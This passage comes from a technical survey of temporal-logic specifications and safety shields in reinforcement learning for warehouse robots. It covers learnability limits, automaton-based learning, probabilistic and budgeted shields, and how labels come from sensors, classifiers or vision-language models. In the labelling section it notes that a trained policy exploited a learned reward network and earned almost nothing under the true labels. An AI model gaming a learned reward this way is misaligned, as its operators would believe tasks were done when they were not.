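2. Until the robot has left the junction at least once, its experience looks the same in both warehouses. The algorithm can only guess, so in at least one of them its chance of producing a near-optimal policy is at most one half. A policy that mixes the two directions equally does not help, because it ends in a collision half the time.
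3. The probability that N attempts all leave the robot at the junction is at least (1 − p)^N.
4. In one of the warehouses, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that means at least 230 attempts if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both warehouses have only three states and two actions, so no information available to the algorithm puts a limit on N. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other non-finitary formula. They look for a behaviour that can continue indefinitely but that a later change would switch from satisfying the formula to violating it, or the reverse, and then label the states of a slightly larger MDP to match.

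The 1,000-step version avoids this problem because very small values of p don't matter. Suppose ε is 0.01. If p is below about 0.00001, even the wrong direction causes a collision within 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time, so either choice is good enough. If p is larger, about 300,000 attempts give the robot a 95% chance of leaving the junction at least once and learning which direction is safe.

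This guarantee covers only the first 1,000 steps. A robot that picks an action ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds and 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. A policy can be optimal for the 1,000-step rule and still collide at step 1,001.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which an engineer's particular warehouse may not be, but the effect also appears in practice. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a similar two-action example with the goal of reaching a particular state. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the experience needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept growing. The labels in the theorem are always correct, so the difficulty lies in the logic and better perception would not remove it.

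Researchers have responded in several ways:

- **Bounding the task.** Some specification languages express only finitary properties, and do so more compactly than LTL, in which "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts.
- **Reporting what the algorithm achieved.** An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues stops when its time runs out and returns a policy together with an ε that it can guarantee. The ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.
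- **Using knowledge of the environment.** Brázdil and colleagues obtain a guarantee if someone declares the smallest transition probability in the MDP. In the junction example, knowing that p is at least 0.001 would be enough. In a real warehouse, someone would have to vouch that no relevant event, such as a pallet shedding its load, is rarer than the declared value.
- **Changing the objective.** Discounted objectives give less weight to distant events, so a finite amount of experience can be enough.

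Yang and colleagues (2023) make the last idea precise. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is learnable with a finite-sample guarantee. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the learning algorithm needs only finite computation.

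Reward machines with a discount factor below 1 pass this test. If no single reward exceeds r in size, the rewards after step H change the total by at most rγ^H/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is below 0.01 after 917 steps. The LTL rule G ¬collision fails the test because a single collision changes its score from 1 to 0, no matter how late it happens.

Yang and colleagues also show that Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme is learnable for any fixed β and γ, and that geometric LTL, a variant whose operators expire at random, is learnable too. If "always" expires with probability θ at each step, the robot only has to avoid collisions until the operator expires. A run that first collides at step k then scores 1 − (1 − θ)^k, which matches policy A's return in the earlier table when β = 1 − θ. The algorithm can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal discounted score, but a policy with such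 a score may still break the original rule with probability 1.

### Automaton size and rare rewards

Automata can be much larger than the formulas they come from. For example, the rule that the robot must be outside the zone exactly ten steps after any alarm is G(alarm → X…X ¬zone) in LTL, with ten X's. A deterministic monitor has to record whether an alarm went off in each of the last ten steps. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus one for violations, and the product MDP multiplies this by the number of world states. Replacing "never collide" with "no collision in 1,000 steps" adds a similar number of states to the monitor, because it has to count the steps.

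Learning can be slow even with a small automaton if it rarely gives a reward. In one task from the differentiable-simulation paper, a cart with a pole has to keep its speed within limits, return to the middle of its track repeatedly, and move the tip of the pole through two heights in order. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, found no useful policy in any training run, even after 100 million steps.

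One remedy is to learn from failed attempts. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) adds the current subgoals to the product state. When the robot misses its target, the algorithm also stores the attempt as if the place the robot reached had been the target, a technique called hindsight experience replay. Average success across four kinds of task was 91.5% with this technique and 12.9% without it.

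Their method also separates safety from progress. For each automaton state, it extracts the condition that prevents the run from reaching a state where acceptance is impossible. For the alarm rule in the restricted state, this condition would be "outside the zone, or the all-clear has just come". One network estimates the reward an action will lead to, and another estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will reach afterwards. The robot takes the most rewarding action whose estimated margin is positive. When the researchers instead used the more common approach of limiting the sum of future safety costs, the success rate on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

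They compared the method with a reward-machine algorithm and with one that learns a separate policy for each subgoal. The tests used three simulated robots, and three of the five tasks included an area to avoid. On those three tasks, the new method's success rates were 60–100%, compared with at most 4% for the reward machines and at most 15% for the separate policies. The lowest figure, 60%, has a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five training runs, which is consistent with three runs that always succeeded and two that never did. On tasks without forbidden areas, the separate policies did about as well as the new method or better in several cases.

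The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without entering the wall or table areas. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm in a cabinet with exactly the same geometry. They prove that a version of the method for finite MDPs converges to an optimal policy, but only with unlimited training, so this does not conflict with the theorem above. The method handles only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent, which excludes F G parked.

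Another remedy is to make the reward change smoothly. For example, a car that starts at 10 m/s must stop between 10 and 20 m ahead, or between 30 and 40 m, without crossing the grass in between. Constant braking of 2.5 to 5 m/s² succeeds, since the stopping distance is v²/(2a). Any other constant rate fails, so a small change in braking usually leaves the reward unchanged. The differentiable-simulation paper replaces each true-or-false label with a number between 0 and 1. A proposition of the form g(s) > 0 gets the value 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))), and the automaton's state becomes a set of probabilities. The simulator can then calculate how a slight change in each action would affect the return.

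With these soft labels, two algorithms that use such gradients reached returns above 0.8 on the cart task within 20 million steps. With ordinary labels, the same algorithms performed much worse in every environment. The returns only approximate the probability of satisfying the formula, for the reasons given above. The soft labels are not estimates of uncertainty, since their values depend on the units of g. A robot 10 cm outside the zone gets a value of 0.475 for *zone* if g measures how far inside the zone it is in metres, but about 0.00005 if g uses centimetres.

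### One policy for many formulas

An operator who often changes a warehouse's rules would not want to train a new controller each time. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses formula progression. At each step, the method turns the remaining formula into a graph, which a neural network encodes as numbers that the policy receives along with its observations. Earlier methods trained the encoder only through the policy's errors, whereas this method also trains it directly on the rewards.

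In a simulated navigation environment with coloured zones, the method achieved the maximum average return of 1.0 on avoidance tasks like those in training. On tasks with more requirements joined by "and" than the training tasks had, its return was 0.74, against 0.55 for an older method, LTL2Action. The method covers only co-safe formulas, which a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterwards. These include "avoid the zone until the delivery" but not the alarm rule.

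Two other recent projects give formulas to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. In *Logic-VLA* (August 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues add an STL formula to the instruction. Their simulated drone might have to visit several places in a warehouse and stay above a certain height for part of the flight. They first trained the model to imitate flights that satisfied a formula, then trained it on 13,494 pairs of comparable flights to favour the one that satisfied the formula over the one that violated it.

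| Formulas in the test | Flights satisfying the formula, before and after | Flights completing the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| used in training | 41.3% → 82.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
| new thresholds or times | 50.0% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| new structures | 56.8% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 87.5% |

The original model never received the formulas, so its 41–57% is the rate at which ordinary flights happened to satisfy them. The trained model still violated the formula in at least about a fifth of flights, which would be far too many for a rule that protects people. A model trained directly to maximise the STL robustness score came close to the new method on formulas used in training, satisfying them in 78.8% of flights, but it completed the task in only 45.0% of flights.

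In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (November 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues replace the instruction with a formula. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm attempts five tasks in a row, their model completed all five in 62.3% of trials, compared with 48.6% for a similar model that received instructions in English. The improvement depended on special pretraining on formulas, without which the model that received logic completed all five in only 30.8% of trials.

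On 128 new formulas for another simulated arm, Liu and colleagues report a 59.6% success rate, counting a formula as solved if any of 256 candidate movements satisfies it. The first candidate satisfied the formula in 18.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the model given English instructions. This comparison does not isolate the effect of logical notation, because the formulas include details, such as the order of steps, that the English instructions may omit. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers trained each model only once.

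The sources of the labels differ less than the methods do:

| Work | Where the labels come from | What the policy receives while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Manganaris and colleagues | functions of the simulator's state; in the navigation tests, obstacles exist only in the formula | world state, automaton state, current subgoals |
| *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* | thresholds on the simulator's state, softened for training | world state, probabilities of the automaton states |
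| *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* | a given labelling function applied to the environment's state | observations, encoding of the remaining formula |
| Wang and colleagues | a monitor that checks recorded positions of the simulated drone against thresholds | images, instruction, fixed formula |
| Liu and colleagues | the benchmarks' own task definitions and success checks | images, state of the robot's joints, fixed formula |

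In the first three rows, the robot needs labels while it acts, because they update the automaton or the remaining formula. The two vision-language-action models don't need labels at that stage, which seems useful in a building without reliable detectors, but they have to infer the task's progress from images because they choose actions using only current observations and a fixed formula. That can work when a bowl has visibly moved to another plate. In the loading bay, unless a warning light stays on, the images look the same whether or not an alarm is outstanding, so they would not be enough to determine whether the robot may enter the zone.

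## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

Training can make violations rare but seldom eliminates them, and a robot that learns by trial and error also breaks rules while learning. A shield is a separate component outside the network that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks any that could make a violation unavoidable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Its method starts from two automata. One is the safety automaton, which is the monitor automaton from the first section. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model that lists what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. The abstraction can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as a pallet's contents, but it has to include every relevant thing the real environment might do.

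Software then turns the two automata into a game between the controller and the environment. Each position in the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. The players take turns: the environment does anything that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks an action. The environment wins if the safety automaton ever reaches its violated state. The positions from which the controller can prevent this forever, however the environment plays, form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible result of it lies in the winning region. (The shields of Rodríguez and colleagues, for rules about integers, have the same purpose.)

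### A corridor solved by hand

Suppose the restricted zone is a dead-end corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from the entrance. Cell 0 is the loading bay outside, which has a wall behind it. At each step the robot moves one cell in, moves one cell out or stays, and the environment then chooses an alarm, an all-clear or no signal.

Under the original alarm rule, the shield would never let the robot enter the zone, because the alarm can go off at any step. The engineers therefore relax the rule. The robot may be in the zone at the step when the alarm goes off and at the next step, but must then stay outside until the all-clear. The monitor now has four states: normal, warned (the alarm has just gone off), restricted and violated.

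To find the winning region, we work backwards from the violated state and collect the losing positions:

1. In the restricted state, a robot in cell 2, 3 or 4 loses. One move is not enough to leave the zone, and the environment can withhold the all-clear.
2. In the warned state, a robot in cell 3 or 4 loses, because after its next move it will be restricted and still in cell 2 or deeper.
3. In the normal state, a robot in cell 4 loses. It can get no further out than cell 3, and an alarm at that moment puts it in a position from step 2.
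4. Another round adds nothing. From cell 3 in the normal state, the robot can move to cell 2, which is a winning position with or without an alarm.

The remaining nine positions form the winning region. The table lists the allowed actions in each.

| Cell | Normal | Warned | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bay) | in, stay | in, stay | stay |
| 1 | in, stay, out | stay, out | out |
| 2 | stay, out | out | losing |
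| 3 | out | losing | losing |
| 4 | losing | losing | losing |

A robot in cell 2 may not go further in, even if no alarm has sounded. A robot that starts in the bay will therefore never reach cell 3, and it cannot fetch goods from cell 4. Giving it four steps to leave instead of two would let it use the whole corridor.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar example with a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and once opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 positions.

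### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and the learning algorithm must be able to handle a list that changes from step to step. If it acts after, the policy can propose any action, and the shield replaces that action if it is unsafe. This second arrangement also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

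When the shield corrects an unsafe action, the learning algorithm can either penalise the policy's proposal or give it the reward earned by the replacement action. For example, if the policy proposes to enter cell 3 and the shield makes the robot stay in cell 2, the proposal can receive the reward for staying. Without a penalty, the policy may go on proposing unsafe actions forever. A penalty discourages these proposals but does not guarantee that they stop, so the shield has to remain in place after training in both cases.

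Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, the robot found the shortest route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* tests shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Each shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

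The shields received perfect labels in these tests. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent received only screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Most Atari games have no abstraction, so Giacobbe and colleagues, who wrote the 43 safety properties described earlier, used the emulator itself as the model. Their shield tries possible continuations in the emulator and blocks an action if it finds that a violation within the next five steps is unavoidable.

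This worked for shallow properties such as *overheat*, which an agent can satisfy by reacting at the last moment, but not for properties where the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames before the violation. A submarine that is deep under water with little oxygen may already be unable to surface in time, even though no violation will occur in the next five steps.

In the corridor, the lookahead has to cover three steps. If the robot enters cell 3 and the alarm goes off, the violation comes two steps later, so a shield that looks only two steps ahead would let the robot in. The computation needed grows quickly with each extra step. With 18 possible joystick commands, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five commands and 3.6 trillion sequences of ten.

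### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields so far treat an alarm that comes once a year like one that comes every minute. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities, normally an MDP, and calculates the lowest risk that the robot can still achieve after each action:

σ(s, a) = min_π Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Pr_π(unsafe within h steps, starting from s′).

Here h is the lookahead, and the minimum is over all policies the robot could follow after a. The shield blocks a if this risk is above a threshold λ.

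In the corridor from the previous section, the probability per step is 0.01 for an alarm and 0.05 for an all-clear. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 leads to a violation only if the alarm goes off at that step and no all-clear comes in the next two steps, so with a long enough lookahead the risk is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.009. Staying in cell 3 for one more step carries the same risk. Going on to cell 4 carries a risk of about 0.018, because the robot also has to come back through cell 3. With λ = 0.01, the shield allows the first two actions and blocks the third.

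However, the shield repeats this calculation at every step, each time assuming that the robot will take the safest route afterwards. It therefore allows the robot to wait in cell 3 indefinitely. A robot that stays there for 100 steps breaks the rule with a probability of about 0.59.

Some shields instead use a relative threshold, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. The table uses invented risks to compare a relative shield, which allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, with an absolute shield that has λ = 0.05.

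| Situation | Risk of each action | Relative shield allows | Absolute shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| open floor | wait 0, turn 0.001, drive 0.02 | wait | wait, turn, drive |
| narrow aisle | wait 0.02, turn 0.03, drive 0.045 | wait, turn | wait, turn, drive |
| skidding towards a person | brake 0.4, swerve 0.7, drive 1 | brake, swerve | nothing |

The relative shield always allows at least one action, but that action may be very dangerous. It is also stricter than necessary on the open floor, where the lowest available risk is zero, because a limit of twice that risk blocks every action with any risk at all. The absolute shield applies the same limit everywhere, but in some states no action meets it.

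### How small risks add up

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a limit on the total risk under an absolute threshold. If the robot takes only allowed actions for n steps, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- the robot starts in a safe state that has at least one allowed action
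- it never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches a safe state without an allowed action
- the shield always receives the true state

Their proof tracks the probability of every state over time, but a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. The risk σ(s, a) includes every case in which the very next state is unsafe, since no later action can undo that. An allowed action therefore leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ.
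2. A robot that is safe now, and has an allowed action to take, is still safe one step later with probability at least 1 − λ.
3. Over n steps, it remains safe with probability at least (1 − λ)^n. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

For λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.63. A threshold that looks strict may therefore promise very little.

| λ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
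| 0.01 | 0.634 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

λ must be about 0.000000035 to keep the bound below 1% for the 288,000 steps of an eight-hour shift, and nobody is likely to know the model's probabilities that precisely.

A robot that rarely takes risks will stay far below the bound, but no tighter bound holds for every environment. Suppose a robot can either wait, which is always safe, or cross a forklift lane and return, with a 1% chance of a collision. The shield allows each crossing because the robot could wait safely forever afterwards, which keeps the total risk ahead at 0.01. A robot that crosses 100 times has a collision with probability 0.63. A longer lookahead would not change this, because the safest behaviour after a crossing carries no risk.

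The corridor violates the second assumption. If the alarm goes off while the robot is in cell 3, the lowest achievable risk rises to about 0.9, and a shield with λ = 0.01 blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues construct environments in which a shielded robot is almost certain to get stuck. They suggest that a stuck system could hand over to a human operator, and that engineers should check before deployment how often this would happen.

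### Limiting the total risk

Engineers usually want to limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that relative shields cannot guarantee such a limit, because two actions that are acceptable separately may exceed it together. It also proves that no shield of the usual kind can enforce the limit without restricting some safe policies.

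For example, a dispatcher sends the robot to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. Each aisle has a safe route and a shortcut with a 20% risk of collision, and the risk for the whole run must not exceed 10%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the aisles has a total risk of 10%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes the shortcut in whichever aisle it is sent to has a risk of 20%. When the robot arrives in A and proposes the shortcut, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the robot would have done in B, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield allows both shortcuts, a policy can exceed the limit, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

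Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow as much as they can while guaranteeing the limit. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices the policy proposed and permits those that keep the worst allowed policy within the limit. The updates have to wait until the run is over, because a shield that updated after every step could allow the shortcut in A during runs that go to A and the shortcut in B during runs that go to B, for a total risk of 20%.

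They compared the shields in four simulated environments, with three agents and three limits each. These are four of the 36 cases, with the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of actions that each shield allowed:

| Environment and agent | Limit | Zero-risk shield | Relative shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slippery corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% |
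| battery management, greedy | 0.01 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% |
| small drone map, cautious | 0.2 | 0; 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.009; 81.0% |
| large drone map, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% |

In the battery case, the relative shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit by a factor of almost 48. In the two drone cases shown here, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield did, but it exceeded the limit in some of the other cases on both maps. Testing only the two drone cases in the table would not have revealed these failures.

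Two other recent methods give the robot a risk budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total risk limit among the steps of a run. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy only for safety. The robot may take the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below the allowance for that step. Otherwise the backup acts. If a total limit of 0.02 is divided equally among 100 steps, each step's allowance is 0.0002. Entering cell 3 of the corridor carries a risk of 0.009, so the robot can never enter it, even after 99 steps without any risk.

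*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot decide where to use the budget. With each action, the policy also sets a remaining budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected value of these budgets is no more than the current budget. In the corridor, a budget of 0.02 allows two steps in cell 3, after which the robot has to leave.

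They prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield allows all safe policies and no unsafe ones. This is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues because here the policy must assign its budget of 0.1 to the two aisles before the dispatcher decides. It can set aside 0.2 for A and nothing for B, or the reverse, but not 0.2 for both. This assignment gives the shield the information it lacked in the earlier example.

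### When the probabilities or the state are unknown

All the calculations above use known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also cover the case where engineers have only data recorded from earlier runs or a simulator. For each probability, they calculate a range that very likely contains the true value, and the shield assumes the worst value in that range.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 steps without an alarm. The single best estimate of the alarm probability is zero, and a shield that used it would let the robot go anywhere in the corridor. The 95% confidence range, however, runs from zero to about 0.003. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built on single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit, while shields built on ranges stayed within it and their agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

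Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee depends on what the robot knows about the probabilities. If they are known, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If the robot has to estimate them during training, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, they prove that the estimates converge, which gives little assurance about the early stages of training. A robot that begins with no data may have to break a rule to find out that an action is dangerous.

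The robot may also be unsure which state it is in. A shield can then track all the states that fit the observations so far and allow only actions that are safe in every one. Suppose the robot in the corridor is in the restricted state and cannot tell whether it is in cell 0 or cell 1. In cell 0 it must stay, because there is a wall behind it, and in cell 1 it must move out. No action is safe in both cells, so the shield can allow nothing, although the robot would have a safe action if it knew where it was.

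To keep such a set, the shield needs information about which observations each state can produce. Engineers might be able to work this out for a laser scanner and a fixed map. Scarbro and colleagues point out that this can be infeasible for camera images, so their shield uses statistically calibrated sets of possible states instead.

### Building one in practice

Engineers have used shields less than the amount of theory would suggest. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to existing software that did not connect to the usual Python tools for reinforcement learning, and to how few people in the field can write the formal model. Their library, TempestPy, connects to those tools, and they also offer a set of grid worlds from which a program generates the model automatically.

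In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well, but it kept falling in throughout training. Each result is an average over five runs. In a second world, an opponent tries to catch the agent. An agent with a zero-risk shield soon learned to reach its goal, but an agent without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent.

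The model and the world came from the same definition, so the model was certain to match the world. For any other environment, the user has to write both the model and a function that translates the robot's observations into the model's states. This function serves much the same purpose as a labelling function, and the proof does not cover mistakes in it. TempestPy also stores every state of the model separately, so for now it works only for small models.

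### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee depends on the model, the labels, the timing and the existence of a safe action. Any of these can fail in the corridor, and each failure looks different to the people running the warehouse.

| Assumption | How it might fail | What the operators would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes everything that can happen. | The floor is wet, and a robot leaving cell 2 needs three steps instead of two. | The monitor records a violation although the shield approved every action. |
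| The labels are correct. | The microphone misses the alarm. | Nothing. The shield and the monitor both remain in the normal state, and the log looks clean. |
| A safe action is available. | A fallen pallet blocks the way out. | If the model includes the pallet, the list of allowed actions is empty and the robot stops or uses a fallback. |
| Actions take effect in time. | The brakes respond one step late. | The robot ends up one cell deeper than the shield intended. |

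An empty list of allowed actions is the easiest failure to notice because the software can report it. TempestPy then offers the least dangerous action available, which keeps the robot moving, but at a risk above the threshold.

In the original construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield that follows the definition literally would stop blocking actions once its abstraction of the environment turned out to be wrong. The definition counts the game as won by the controller as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, and every action is allowed from a won position. This makes sense for the proof, which only covers environments that match the abstraction, but an engineer would do better to make the robot stop and call for help.

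Delays in the shield itself matter less if engineers compute it in advance. In tests by Heck and colleagues, even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second, including simulation time. A shield that searches for safe continuations while the robot is moving has to finish searching within each step.

A missed label is the hardest failure to detect. If the shield and the monitor use the same microphone, the monitor cannot reveal the shield's mistake. Someone would have to compare the robot's log with an independent record, such as the building's alarm log.

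### Whether shields are too cautious

A shield that accounts for everything the model permits arguably leaves the robot too little freedom. In Heck and colleagues' slippery corridor, the greedy agent reached a bad state in only 12.5% of runs without a shield, yet the zero-risk shield allowed just 2% of the agent's actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, some environment fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in that environment the action would carry a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. A more permissive shield would therefore not be safe in every environment that the abstraction describes, so if the shield blocks too much, the problem is in the abstraction or the rule.

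This shows engineers where to look. In the hand-solved corridor, the shield keeps the robot from going past cell 2 because the model allows the alarm to go off without warning. If the building's alarm system could warn the robot two steps in advance, the engineers could add this to the model, and the shield would allow all four cells. The reply does not help when the model is already accurate and the danger is real. The company then has to accept some risk or have a person handle the goods in cell 4, and that person may also need to leave quickly.

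## Building the system that assigns the labels

The shields, monitors and rewards described so far all take labels as input, and most of the experiments read those labels from a simulator. In a working warehouse, the labels have to come from somewhere else. They have five main sources, which engineers often combine, for example by using a simulator to produce training data for a classifier.

| Source of labels | Who supplies the meaning | What it needs | How it typically fails |
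|---|---|---|---|
| simulator's state | the programmer who writes a test on the simulator's variables | access to every variable | does not exist outside the simulator |
| hand-written rule on sensors | the engineer who picks the sensor and threshold | no training data, but tuning at each site | meets a case the engineer did not foresee |
| trained classifier | the people who label the examples | many labelled observations, including unsafe ones | errs in situations unlike the examples |
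| pretrained vision-language model | whoever words the question, and the people whose captions the model learned from | few or no examples from the site | misjudges spatial relations, or takes a word in a different sense from the company's |
| task reward | whoever decides which runs succeeded | many complete runs and a known formula | learns labels that fit the rewards but mean something else |

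### Rules written by hand

Even in a simulator, somebody has to choose the test that decides which states are unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) simulates a robot arm that must lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. Its code counts a red block as fallen when the block is within 1 radian of the ground plane, so a block leaning about 33° from upright counts as fallen. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses labels of this kind to train a classifier that works from images alone.

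Outside a simulator, engineers write similar tests on sensor readings, but some rules are hard to test this way. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) describes a drone that must not fly over red flowers but may fly over other flowers. An engineer would normally need colour thresholds or a specially trained image model, and a colour threshold would also detect a red tarpaulin. The pixel checks for the Atari games had the same weakness, even though the games' images are much simpler.

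### Training a classifier on labelled examples

Li and colleagues first trained a labelling function, then used it to produce the rewards for every later task. Their first test environment was a grid with six coloured shapes and five propositions, one for each of three colours and two shapes. For training data, they collected 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps each. In the second environment, a robot gripper handled two drawers and three boxes, and the researchers recorded 350 trajectories by driving the robot by hand. Hand-written code labelled both datasets, although human annotators could do this instead.

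The agents then learned new tasks from the rewards that the trained labeller gave them, and the researchers scored them with the true labels:

| Task | Average return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 1 |
| visit all six objects in a prescribed order of colours | 0.94 | 1 |
| visit three colours in order and avoid triangles | 1.00 | 1 |
| find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.61 | 1 |

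The comparison includes no agent trained on true labels, so the shortfall in the last row may come from the learning algorithm rather than the labeller. On two other tasks, which reward the agent for repeating a behaviour, the method matched the best known return, but that best return appears to be the method's own score.

One alternative they tried skipped the propositions and trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task. In the drawer environment, the resulting policy earned high rewards according to that network but almost none according to the true labels. A policy trained against a learned proposition labeller can exploit the labeller's errors in the same way, by finding states that it wrongly counts as success.

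Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the proposition becomes true. The usual threshold is 0.5, according to *LogSTOP* (2025). With that threshold, a detector that gives a half-hidden worker a score of 0.4 reports that nobody is there. The threshold is therefore part of the labelling function, and a safety engineer might set it much lower for *near_person* than for *cleared*.

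### Asking a pretrained model

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image without training at the site. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works for planning. A program turns each proposition into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a conventional planner uses the model's answers to determine the current state of the world. The program checks that each action is possible before it is taken and that it had the expected effect afterwards.

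They tested 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five:

| | Coloured blocks on a table | Simulated household |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, model labels and planner plans | 46% | 5% |
| Tasks solved, model chooses actions directly | 9% | 34% |

Accuracy on individual propositions explains much of the difference. With the blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was on, left of or right of another. In the household, even the strongest were less than 90% accurate at judging whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. An episode can require as many as 120 such judgements, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If errors were independent, a labeller with 99% accuracy would get all 120 right about 30% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would do so about three times in a million. Real errors tend to cluster, so these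 figures are only a rough guide.

When a model wrongly labelled an action impossible, the planner could reach a dead end, and when it wrongly labelled one possible, the robot kept attempting it. Asking the models to reason step by step brought no consistent improvement. GPT-5.2 showed the same contrast between the two environments as the open models. Much stronger models have come out since, but the simulator supplied the truth of every proposition that was out of view, which a real household would not do.

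It seems better to have a model label single moments and leave the timing to an automaton. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), researchers swapped frames in videos and tested whether small open models could detect the change. Four of the models scored between 49.7% and 53.3%, close to chance, while people scored 83.8%. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found language models very effective at labelling individual propositions, but neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula reliably improved their accuracy at judging whether a whole temporal rule held. *RT-NeuS* (2026) describes a video system that separates the two tasks. A model detects propositions in short groups of frames, and a separate program calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

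Sakano and colleagues propose a similar division for drones but have reported no measurements so far. An image model gives each pixel a confidence for every word in the operator's rules, such as "grass" or "water". The penalty for flying over that pixel is the average of the words' penalties, weighted by confidence. If grass has a penalty of 1 and water 100, a pixel that is 95% grass and 5% water has a penalty of 5.95. A separate monitor checks rules about timing, such as leaving the grass within five seconds.

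When a pretrained model assigns the labels, much of a proposition's definition depends on how the question is worded. "Is the robot in the restricted zone?" doesn't specify whether the robot's forks count, so the label depends on how the model interprets the question. "Is any part of the robot or its load over the yellow line?" makes clear that the forks count, but it only works if the model can detect the line.

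### Learning the labels from reward

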